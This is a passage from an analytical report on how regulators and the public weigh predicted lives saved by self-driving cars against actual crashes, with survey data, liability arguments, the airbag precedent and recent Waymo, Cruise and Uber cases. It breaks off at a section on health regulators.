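A net saving of lives is a strong reason to permit the machine. If the machine doesn't shift much risk onto a vulnerable group, and the company corrects serious faults, a regulator who still refuses needs a reason important enough to justify the extra deaths.

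A duty to use the machine needs more support than permission to use it. Dakota Digital Academy's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a duty makes every alternative wrong, while a permissible choice can be one of several. Bhargava and Berkey think their conditions would justify both this duty and a ban on selling new human-driven cars, which they compare to compulsory vaccination. The Ethics Commission, by contrast, thought a general improvement in safety could not by itself justify forcing people to use autonomous cars, because people should be free to turn down a technology and some enjoy driving.

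The Commission's position is not entirely consistent, since it used the example of compulsory vaccination to explain why programming cars to minimise casualties might be acceptable. Its appeal to freedom is convincing when the driver bears most of the danger, but much less so when a pedestrian does. For now, the cost and limited availability of driverless cars are better reasons not to require them.

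The argument for limiting liability is that lawsuits could stop companies from developing cars that would save lives. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think that a state may have a moral reason to design its liability rules to encourage this development. But they also cite the warning that full protection from liability would weaken companies' incentive to make their cars safer, which would undermine the purpose of the exemption.

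Even if deployment saves lives overall, the company may still owe something to the people it harms. The family of a pedestrian killed by a robotaxi gains nothing from the survival of strangers, and those strangers can't waive the family's claim. Paying the family doesn't reduce the number of lives saved unless the payments are large enough to keep robotaxis off the road.

A rough calculation suggests that compensation for deaths alone would not make self-driving cars prohibitively expensive. If a company paid $9.4 million for every death in crashes involving its cars, and those cars had 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles (80% below the 2025 national rate), the cost would be about two cents a mile. At the national rate, it would be about ten cents. Injury claims and legal fees would add to this, and juries might award far more for an outrageous error. But the safer the cars are, the less their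 maker should need an exemption from liability.

Liability rules need not make the company pay for every crash. The Ethics Commission compared automated cars to airbags, which occasionally kill someone when they inflate wrongly. It called such a death a wrong, but would not hold the manufacturer liable if the company had done everything that could reasonably be expected to prevent it. Koopman and Widen would hold the computer to the standard of a competent human driver and make the manufacturer responsible when the computer falls short. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider a tax or compulsory insurance that would spread the cost among everyone who uses the cars. This would compensate victims without bankrupting manufacturers, but manufacturers would have less reason to fix faults unless they paid part of the cost.

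Protecting the company can also shift the blame onto someone with less control. After Herzberg's death, Uber's backup driver received probation for endangerment, while the company settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charges. Federal investigators found that the driver had not been watching the road, but they also found serious failings in Uber's safety culture. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that blaming a person for a death they had no real chance of preventing is a form of defamation. In a robotaxi with no driver, nobody in the car has that chance, so an exemption for the company could leave the victim's family with no one to hold responsible.

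## Do predicted savings change how much risk people accept?

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the benefits of various activities with the deaths they caused. He assumed that society had already found an acceptable balance between the two by trial and error. On that assumption, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in those others impose on them. They also accept more risk when the benefit is larger, so a promise of saved lives ought to lead them to accept more.

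In the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked volunteers to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. Two broad factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the pattern in the ratings. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of one of their papers, the results cast doubt on Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks. Nuclear power, for example, is imposed on people, but they also find it unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, so it is hard to tell which of these they object to.

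This research suggests that people will want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Driving is familiar and drivers feel in control of it, whereas driverless cars are new, their passengers can't control them, and a fault shared between cars could kill several people at once.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent used surveys of 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China to compare the risks people accept from driverless and human-driven cars. Some participants considered human-driven cars and the others driverless ones. Each person rated how acceptable various risks were, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups would accept. For deaths, the acceptable risk was 5.5 times lower for driverless cars in South Korea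 and 4.7 times lower in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 and 2.4 times lower. The Chinese answers on deaths first appeared in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019).

The researchers summarise this as a demand for cars four to five times as safe, which means 75–80% less risk. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, so they already meet the standard for injuries.

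But the risks people say they would accept can be very different from the risks they live with. Half of the Korean participants would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year. The actual rate was 8.5 per 100,000, and Koreans still used the roads. The ratio between the risks accepted for the two kinds of car is probably more reliable than either risk level alone, though the participants, who were recruited in places such as parks and shopping malls, weren't a representative sample.

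Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept a driverless car that was 10% safer, the margin in RAND's early-release policy. Most respondents thought they were very safe drivers, and those who did wanted a larger safety margin. The median respondent believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

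Most drivers can be safer than average if a few very dangerous drivers raise the average risk. But in a second survey of 896 people, at least half claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers or more, which can't be true of half the population.

The third study tested whether this overconfidence causes the high demands. The researchers told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. These participants' average rating of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on driverless cars did not fall significantly. Overconfidence is therefore associated with high demands but is probably not their main cause.

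Liu and colleagues suggest that people accept less risk from self-driving cars because they trust them less. They told 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students about a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car of exactly average safety. Both groups trusted the self-driving car less (5.4 against 6.4 out of 10 in China) and found its risk less acceptable. Lower trust statistically accounted for the difference in acceptable risk, while fear had more to do with whether the Korean students would ride. The students gave all their ratings at the same time, so the results can't show that distrust came first.

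### Telling people about the lives saved

There is little direct evidence on whether predicted savings change the risk people accept. The closest comes from DG Cities, a British consultancy that surveyed 1,000 people in December 2024. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 37% would use an automated vehicle as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That rose to 57% if the vehicle were slightly safer, and to about three in four if it were much safer. In a second survey in February 2025, support for introducing the vehicles widely was almost twice as high when the promised effect was a 10% cut in deaths and serious injuries rather than no change.

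Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* reports a similar result from DG Cities, in which the prospect of a cut of just 5% raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters. A 5% cut would be about 1,500 people a year, based on Suraci's figure of 29,711 people killed or seriously injured in Britain in 2023.

These are large effects for small savings, and they seem to contradict the American survey, in which hardly anyone would ride in a car that was 10% safer. Differences in the questions probably explain part of this. Shariff and colleagues asked people for a minimum on a scale from 0 to 100, which encourages high answers, whereas DG Cities asked whether people would support the vehicles if a stated condition were met.

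A projection of lives saved is also more likely to persuade people to support a policy than to get into a car. At the 2025 American death rate, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 18 million chance of involving a death. A car that cut this by 80% would reduce the chance by about 1 in 23 million, which few passengers would notice or care about. The same cut looks much more impressive as a national total.

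The British questions also presented the saving as certain. In reality, people have to decide whether to believe a prediction from someone who may profit from it. Liu and colleagues came a little closer to testing this when they told 120 Korean students that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. These students were about as willing to ride as those offered a human driver (5.6 against 6.0 out of 10, a difference that chance could explain). Willingness had been 4.6 for a self-driving taxi of average safety, so the statistic seems to have helped, although the two groups took part in separate surveys. But students were still more afraid with the safer taxi than with a human driver (5.4 against 3.5).

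Suraci thinks campaigns could raise support by teaching people how dangerous the roads already are. In the first DG Cities survey, 92% of respondents underestimated the number of people killed or seriously injured, and the average guess was 11,402. Such campaigns may work, but correcting people's views of their own driving didn't make them more willing to accept driverless cars.

The evidence on how a particular victim affects people's acceptance of risk is also indirect. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by AAA, the American motoring association, in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Uber's test car had killed Elaine Herzberg the month before the second poll. A fatal Tesla crash was also in the news, so the polls can't show how much of the increase was due to Herzberg's death.

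### What people say and what they do

In 2025, about six in ten American drivers told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% would trust one, up from 9% the year before. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports a sample of 888 adults and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so some of that increase may be chance. In 2022, 15% had trusted the cars.

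Americans also became less comfortable with robotaxis over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, though more comfortable with fully automated trains, according to *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026). Their most common worry was a malfunction. Broderick (2026) reported in October, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that the public may now be warming to the cars. The British are warier. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, 73% of them were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in the eight countries.

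Over part of the same period, Waymo's trips in California grew by about 15% a month on average. This growth is consistent with the polls, because a robotaxi company needs only a small minority of people to be willing passengers. Batur and Pendyala report that about 7% of 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had taken a driverless ride, compared with the 13% who told AAA they would trust one. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used such a service, and most doubted its safety.

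People's opinion of a service and their intention to use it can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it. Someone may dislike robotaxis in general and still take one because it is cheap or close by.

People with more exposure to the cars seem more positive. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about driverless taxis already in full service, 66% of respondents thought the taxis were safe to use, and more than 76% said seeing more people use them increased their trust. We can't attribute the whole gap between the 66% and AAA's 13% to experience, because the surveys asked different people different questions, and those who try a new service usually trusted it more to begin with. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would have to offer rides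 to a random selection of people and survey everyone afterwards.

Health chatbots have also spread without proof that they save lives. A third of American adults had consulted one in the past year, but they didn't necessarily trust it, and many may have used it only because it was quicker than an appointment. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments in which people resisted an algorithm's medical diagnoses even when they were as good as a human's.

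### When a promise of safety fails

Promising too much could make the public reaction to a crash worse. Shariff and colleagues base this concern on Koehler and Gershoff's research into betrayal aversion, a special dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect. Participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. In another experiment, participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted an added chance of failure 100 times as large as the chance of harm they avoided.

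If a company sells robotaxis mainly as a way to save lives, people may therefore react as they did to the smoke alarm when one of them kills someone. Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies should talk more about convenience. This is a reasonable inference, but neither experiment varied how much safety a company promised and then measured trust after a crash.

Some evidence suggests that people judge driverless cars more harshly than human drivers after identical crashes. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants blamed the driverless car more than a human driver, and trusted it less, in five of six scenarios. The result was sharply reversed in the sixth, and a follow-up experiment traced this to how capable people thought the vehicle was. Claims about what a car can do might therefore change how people judge its crashes.

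Admitting uncertainty may have a drawback too. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), passengers in a driving simulator became more anxious when detailed explanations showed that the car had misread its surroundings. But hearing about an error during a ride is very different from reading that a death rate has a wide confidence interval, and the experiment doesn't show whether such a statement would reduce support.

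The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops with drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants said that having safety data available made them more trusting, even though they might not look at all of it. They distrusted information directly from manufacturers and had most confidence in independent certification and real-world safety results. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely mentioned casualty figures. A projection of lives saved may matter less to people who think this way than a video of the car handling a difficult junction.

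### Is public caution a bias?

The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argued in *Risk within reason* that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers, to harm caused by action rather than inaction, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate. They also argued that society does too little about familiar risks, such as driving. On this view, the demand for cars four or five times as safe as human drivers is a mistake that leads to more deaths, and officials should try to correct it or at least not repeat it.

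On the other view, people are sensibly discounting claims they can't check. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a company's safety figure is right and a 30% chance that its cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers. If the company claims a 10% improvement, the expected risk is 23% higher than with a human driver (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.23). If it claims an 80% improvement, the expected risk is 26% lower. This person would refuse the first car and accept the second, and so would seem to demand extreme safety while wanting only a modest real improvement.

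Even the reaction to Herzberg's death was partly reasonable. Uber's test cars had driven only a small fraction of the distance human drivers cover per death, so the crash was some evidence that Uber's cars were dangerous. It was much weaker evidence about other companies' cars.

Discounting can't easily explain why students preferred a human driver to a machine when the researchers stated that the two were equally safe. Either the students didn't believe the statement or they disliked the machine for some other reason. A passenger may want someone in the car who can help in an emergency, so preferring a human driver isn't necessarily a mistake about risk.

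How reasonable the caution is depends on which cars people have in mind. Waymo's injury record makes it hard to justify refusing its cars on safety grounds on the streets where they already drive. But most polls ask about self-driving cars in general, including those from companies without a comparable record. Electronic Specifier reports that only 30% of the British public would trust manufacturers to assess themselves. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Together, these results seem to reflect a demand for proof of safety more than a fear of the technology.

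To help separate the two explanations, researchers could show randomly assigned groups the same estimate of lives saved, attributed to either a manufacturer or an independent regulator. The regulator's figure should raise acceptance much more than the manufacturer's if people mainly distrust unverified claims, but the source should make little difference if they mainly dislike the technology.

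## How do road regulators weigh predicted savings against crashes that have happened?

American road regulators often have to put a monetary value on the lives a rule is predicted to save. Officials must analyse the costs and benefits of every transport rule they propose or adopt, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, and predicted savings count in that analysis. They count for much less after a crash, when the legal question is mostly whether the vehicle has a dangerous fault.

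### The price of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. This is the US Department of Transportation's current figure, for 2025, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes. Goodall quoted the 2014 value, $9.4 million.

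An analyst then works out

net benefit = (deaths prevented − deaths caused) × $14.2 million + other benefits − other costs.

Suppose a rule adds $100 to the price of each of 16 million new vehicles, for a total cost of $1.6 billion. If preventing deaths were its only benefit, the rule would have to prevent about 113 of them over the vehicles' lifetimes to justify that cost.

The same method gives a small figure for a robotaxi. The average Waymo drives about 52,000 miles a year. If it is 80% safer than ordinary traffic, it prevents about 0.00046 deaths a year, which is worth $6,500. Over five years that comes to $32,500, far less than the $150,000 The Economist gave as the car's price. The car may still be a good investment, because passengers pay for the rides and the sum leaves out injuries. But at that price, lives saved alone would not justify a government buying the cars or requiring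 people to use them.

American agencies also conventionally discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year. At 3%, a death prevented in 20 years counts for 55% as much as one prevented today, and at 7% it counts for 26% as much. Most of the lives saved in RAND's early-release scenario are saved decades after the cars go on sale, so discounting would shrink the benefits much more than the harm from early crashes.

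The formula counts every death equally, regardless of who dies. It also depends on the predicted number of deaths, and regulators rarely check that prediction afterward, though researchers did for airbags.

### Airbags

In 1984 NHTSA issued the rule that led to the spread of airbags, and in 1991 Congress made them compulsory for later models. Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham compared the 1984 forecast with what happened in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (2002). NHTSA had overestimated how well airbags work and how many people would die without them, and underestimated how many would wear seat belts. All three errors made airbags look better than they were. Thompson and colleagues still concluded that airbags were a reasonable investment.

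Airbags also killed people. To cushion someone before they hit the dashboard, an airbag has to inflate very fast, and its force is greatest at the start. It can kill anyone who is right up against it, such as a baby in a rear-facing seat or an unbelted child thrown forward when the driver brakes. Most of these deaths happened in low-speed crashes that the victims would probably have survived without the airbag. NHTSA's counts rose as follows:

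| | Estimated lives saved | Confirmed deaths from airbags | Children among those deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 1,664 | 52 | 32 |
| February 1997 | over 1,750 | 62 | 38 |
| Spring 2000 | 5,303 | 158 | 92 |

By 2000 airbags had saved about 34 people for each person they killed. The ratio was 75 to 1 for drivers but only about 8 to 1 for front-seat passengers, who included all the children. Airbags were very successful overall, but they also transferred risk between occupants, which is not visible in the overall ratio. The figures for 1996 come from NHTSA's proposal to let manufacturers fit weaker airbags, those for 1997 from its *Lower Powered Air Bags*, and those for 2000 from its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000).

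NHTSA kept airbags because they saved more lives than they took, but it also acted to reduce the deaths they caused. From 1997 it let manufacturers use less force, and it told parents to put children in the back. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999. Over their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 66% fewer deaths caused by airbags per registered vehicle than models from the two previous years. The 2000 rule required airbags that either stay off when a child is too close or inflate gently enough not to cause serious harm.

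Making airbags gentler could also make them less effective in fast crashes. NHTSA had to choose a speed for its crash test with unbelted dummies, and it picked 25 miles per hour, the lower of two proposals. It argued that the uncertainty was "best resolved at this point in favor of minimizing risk". Public Citizen, a consumer group, used the argument from lives saved to demand a stricter test at 30, and accused the government of having "signed death warrants for thousands of people". NHTSA sensibly made its choice provisional and planned several years of research before a final decision, since nobody yet had the data to settle the disagreement.

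The 2000 rule also shows that a projection of lives saved can depend on how people behave. NHTSA expected airbags to save more than 3,200 people a year once every vehicle had them, but only about 2,400 if 85% of people wore seat belts, because most of the people airbags had saved were unbelted.

The airbag precedent supports deploying a technology that causes some deaths, provided the regulator counts those deaths separately and makes manufacturers reduce them. It sets a higher standard for driverless cars in one way, because a company can often fix a software fault across its whole fleet within days. Weaker airbags went only into new cars, so the dangerous ones stayed on the road for years.

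### Who has to prove what

For driverless cars, the burden of proof depends on the country and on the decision:

| Decision | Who has to show what | Do predicted lives saved count? |
|---|---|---|
| US safety standard | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Yes, when NHTSA writes the standard |
| US exemption | The manufacturer shows that safety does not suffer | They can, as part of the public interest |
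| US recall | The manufacturer or NHTSA identifies a safety defect | No |
| California permit | The company satisfies the state that its cars are safe to operate | Not as an offset to a hazard |
| UK authorisation | The company shows that the car meets national safety principles | Yes, but they are not enough |
| EU approval | The manufacturer satisfies an authority before sale | Only through a comparison with existing transport |

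American manufacturers can sell a car without the government's approval once they certify that it meets federal standards. NHTSA can test it afterwards. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* points out that driverless cars are legal on the same terms, although none of those standards covers how well an automated system drives. Federal law therefore doesn't require anyone to show that a driverless car drives safely before it carries passengers, though companies must report crashes afterwards.

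A company comes closest to having to prove overall safety to NHTSA when it seeks an exemption, which a car without a steering wheel or pedals may need. Recalls work differently, and the Cato Institute complained in 2009 that NHTSA estimated the costs of its standards but not of recalls. Omitting that estimate seems right for a safety fault that software can fix, because even a company with an excellent record has no good reason to keep a fault it can remove.

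California requires companies to get permission before operating self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and another agency licenses passenger services. The DMV can suspend or restrict a permit if the cars are unsafe or the company has misrepresented their safety.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles designed to ensure both that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads become safer overall than they would otherwise be. A car that beats the average only because the average includes drunk drivers should fail this test, even if it would save lives. Waymo might well pass on injuries, since a rough estimate is that its cars have 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would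 if none were drunk or distracted. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify important safety information. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold. Rules from 2022 let manufacturers sell up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year if they show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The rules suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate. No company could drive enough before approval to show that its vehicles meet this limit, since it would take about 750 million miles without a death. A manufacturer that added 1,500 cars a year, each driving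 as far as a Waymo, would need about four years to cover that distance. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on simulation, track tests and audits.

United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, take a similar approach. The 2021 regulation on automated lane-keeping compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. A broader UN draft relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

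### Federal bills and rules in 2026

In 2026, American officials moved faster to remove rules written for human drivers than to write new ones for machines. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that only a computer can drive, though these cars would still have to stop within the same distance. Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) lists wipers, defrosters and gear selectors among the other requirements that may be dropped. These changes reduce the need for exemptions, and they look reasonable because removing the brake pedal from a car with no driver will cause few deaths.

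On the same day, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme it had proposed in January 2025. Companies that joined would have reported more data and could have received exemptions in return. NHTSA expected few companies to take part, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Industry groups had called the reporting a burden, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory. Both objections reflect how little a voluntary programme offers companies, which can already put cars that meet the standards on the road.

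Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, announced plans in July for tests of autonomous cars' "behavioral competencies", meaning how well they handle particular situations. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison also said it was "not acceptable" for the cars to get in the way of emergency crews. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill on the same problem, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

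The main bill in Congress is the SELF DRIVE Act. It would require each manufacturer to maintain a safety case covering, among other things, emergency vehicles, school buses and local traffic laws, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup* (2026). It would also override state laws on driverless cars. A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 on February 10. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, though she expected a bipartisan law eventually, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

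AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that a separate bill would raise the limit on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. If all 90,000 were robotaxis that each drove as far as one of Waymo's and were 80% safer than ordinary traffic, the vehicles exempted in a single year would save about 41 lives a year. If they were twice as dangerous as ordinary traffic, they would cause about 51 more deaths a year, so the evidence required for an exemption matters a great deal at that scale.

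Driverless trucks have had much wider support. On May 22, the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that includes a framework for them. Its main requirement is a safety case showing that a truck performs "at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle", according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). (Despite that title, only the committee had passed the bill.) The government would have two years to write the standard. "Human-driven" is a looser benchmark than Britain's careful and competent driver, and how strict it was would depend heavily on which human drivers officials chose. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess, and that the existing highway law had to be renewed by September 30.

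Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act relied heavily on the argument that self-driving cars would save lives. Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's chairman, called the cars "a tool to save lives" and blamed human error for most crashes, a share that older versions of the argument put at 94%, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, went further and accused the lawyers who oppose the cars of protecting an industry that profits when people are hurt in crashes.

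Opponents also cited the death toll. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, noted that the United States already has a much worse road death rate than other developed countries. He argued that some of the proposals were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would weaken existing protections. Democrats on the panel thought it was too early to remove the states' authority over safety, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026).

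Even if the cars save lives, the case for Congress overriding state laws depends on whether those laws keep safe cars off the road. New York's ban on driverless taxis does, but California's permits didn't stop Waymo from building a large service there. If state powers ended before NHTSA had finished its safety-case rule, nobody would have clear authority to check how the cars drive. Congress could avoid this by letting state rules lapse only when the federal ones take effect.

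States and cities have made their own decisions. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that on November 12 a committee in Washington, D.C. rejected a bill to allow driverless taxis.

### Decisions after crashes and near misses

When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, there was no good evidence that Uber's cars would save anyone. They were prototypes with safety drivers, and the New York Times reported that the company had struggled to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Uber stopped testing everywhere, and eight days after the crash the governor of Arizona suspended its permission to test in the state. He rightly didn't stop other companies, since one company's failure isn't evidence about all of them. Waymo launched its commercial taxi service in the Phoenix area that December.

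In September 2023, Cruise reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over their first million driverless miles. Cruise had commissioned the comparison itself, and a million miles is very few for comparing rates of serious injury. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. The DMV said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

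The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, both because it considered the cars unsafe and because it thought Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The second reason was probably the stronger one. A single crash is weak evidence of an average rate, but a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash gives regulators reason to doubt its other figures, including those showing a benefit.

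By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing buses that had stopped for children, some of them after the company had changed its software. No injuries were known. Waymo was by then reporting 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. NHTSA opened an investigation and Waymo recalled the software, but its cars stayed on the road. The district asked Waymo not to drive while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. The precaution would have added little risk. Based on the earlier estimate of 1.8 lives saved a year, stopping the whole fleet nationwide for four hours each school day would lead to about one extra death every seven years, assuming the cars drove equally at all hours. The effect of stopping only in Austin would have been negligible.

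On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14, according to its model. That may be true for a driver who was also going 17, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. A company's comparison with a simulated driver is useful evidence, but its result depends on when the simulation starts. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. Two and a half weeks later, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) placed a video about the collision above its report on the SELF DRIVE vote.

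In February 2026, New York Governor Hochul withdrew her proposal to allow limited commercial driverless services outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Transport workers' unions had opposed it, and no crash prompted the withdrawal. Waymo's record from other states was by then the strongest evidence of benefit that any of these officials had, but it made the least difference. Jobs are a legitimate concern for legislators, but refusing the cars to protect jobs is different from refusing them over safety.

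California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after repeated warning signs. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving earlier in the year because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed. On November 5, after freeway service had resumed, three Waymos entered a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. On November 11, the DMV concluded that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways and barred them under both the deployment and driverless testing permits, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans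 Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered it, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't count against this decision, because the comparison leaves out freeways. The DMV restricted the cars where there was a known hazard and little evidence of benefit, and left them on the streets where the evidence is good. Keeping the cars off freeways for a year would also lead to few extra deaths, about 0.2 across the country if freeways made up a tenth of Waymo's miles and its cars were 80% safer there too. A single high-speed crash into a road crew could easily kill more people.

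### Collecting evidence while the cars are in use

Mileage is the simplest thing missing from federal data. Without it, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its researchers also had to rely on companies' own descriptions to decide which crashes to count.

The federal bills would only partly fix this. The House committee's summary of the SELF DRIVE Act mentions requirements to track crashes, and the highway bill would require a study of whether current crash reports are adequate, but neither bill's summary mentions mileage. Companies already know how far their cars drive, so reporting it would take little work. If NHTSA also required separate totals by city, road type and major software version, outsiders could check whether a safety record from slow streets holds on faster ones. Companies may consider some of those details commercially sensitive, but NHTSA could publish them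 after a delay.

With mileage data, regulators could let a fleet grow in stages, each with limits fixed in advance. Suppose a new company starts with 100 cars on streets like Waymo's. If they drive as far as Waymo's cars do, they will cover 2 million miles in under five months. Human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes over that distance. The regulator could let the company expand if it has had no more than two, and suspend it as soon as it reaches 13. Anything in between would mean more driving with the same number of cars. The limits would work as follows:

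| True injury-crash rate | Chance of permission to expand | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 80% below human drivers | 81% | Almost none |
| Same as human drivers | 2% | 4% |
| Twice that of human drivers | Almost none | 74% |

The trial would be fairly safe. Even if the cars were twice as deadly as ordinary traffic, 2 million miles would cause only about 0.02 extra deaths on average. But this system would be much stricter than RAND's 10% policy, because a company with cars 10% safer than human drivers would probably stay in the middle for a long time. A regulator who wanted to let such cars expand would have to accept weaker evidence or wait for many more miles.

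Fixing the limits beforehand stops the company from explaining away a bad result and stops an official from shutting it down over a single crash that the rule allowed for. It also keeps repeated checks from raising the chance of a false alarm. If a regulator applies an ordinary 5% test at five points as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Medical trials avoid this by planning the checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one.

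A limit on injury crashes would have missed Waymo's problems with school buses and construction zones, because nobody was hurt. Regulators also need limits on dangerous behaviour, which can reveal a problem much sooner, since a car may pass many stopped buses before it hits a child. Morrison's behavioural tests could provide a check before deployment. After deployment, companies would have to report how many stopped buses or closed lanes their cars met and how many they handled wrongly. Inspectors would need access to the original video and sensor records, because Cruise's case showed that a regulator can't rely on the company's own account of its worst crash.

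## How do health regulators weigh predicted benefits against harm to patients?

Since 1962, a drug company in the United States has had to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas a carmaker can certify its own vehicles. Economists and doctors have argued ever since about how many patients this requirement protects and how many die waiting for new drugs. Much of the reasoning in the dispute over medical AI comes from that argument.

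### Who gets the blame

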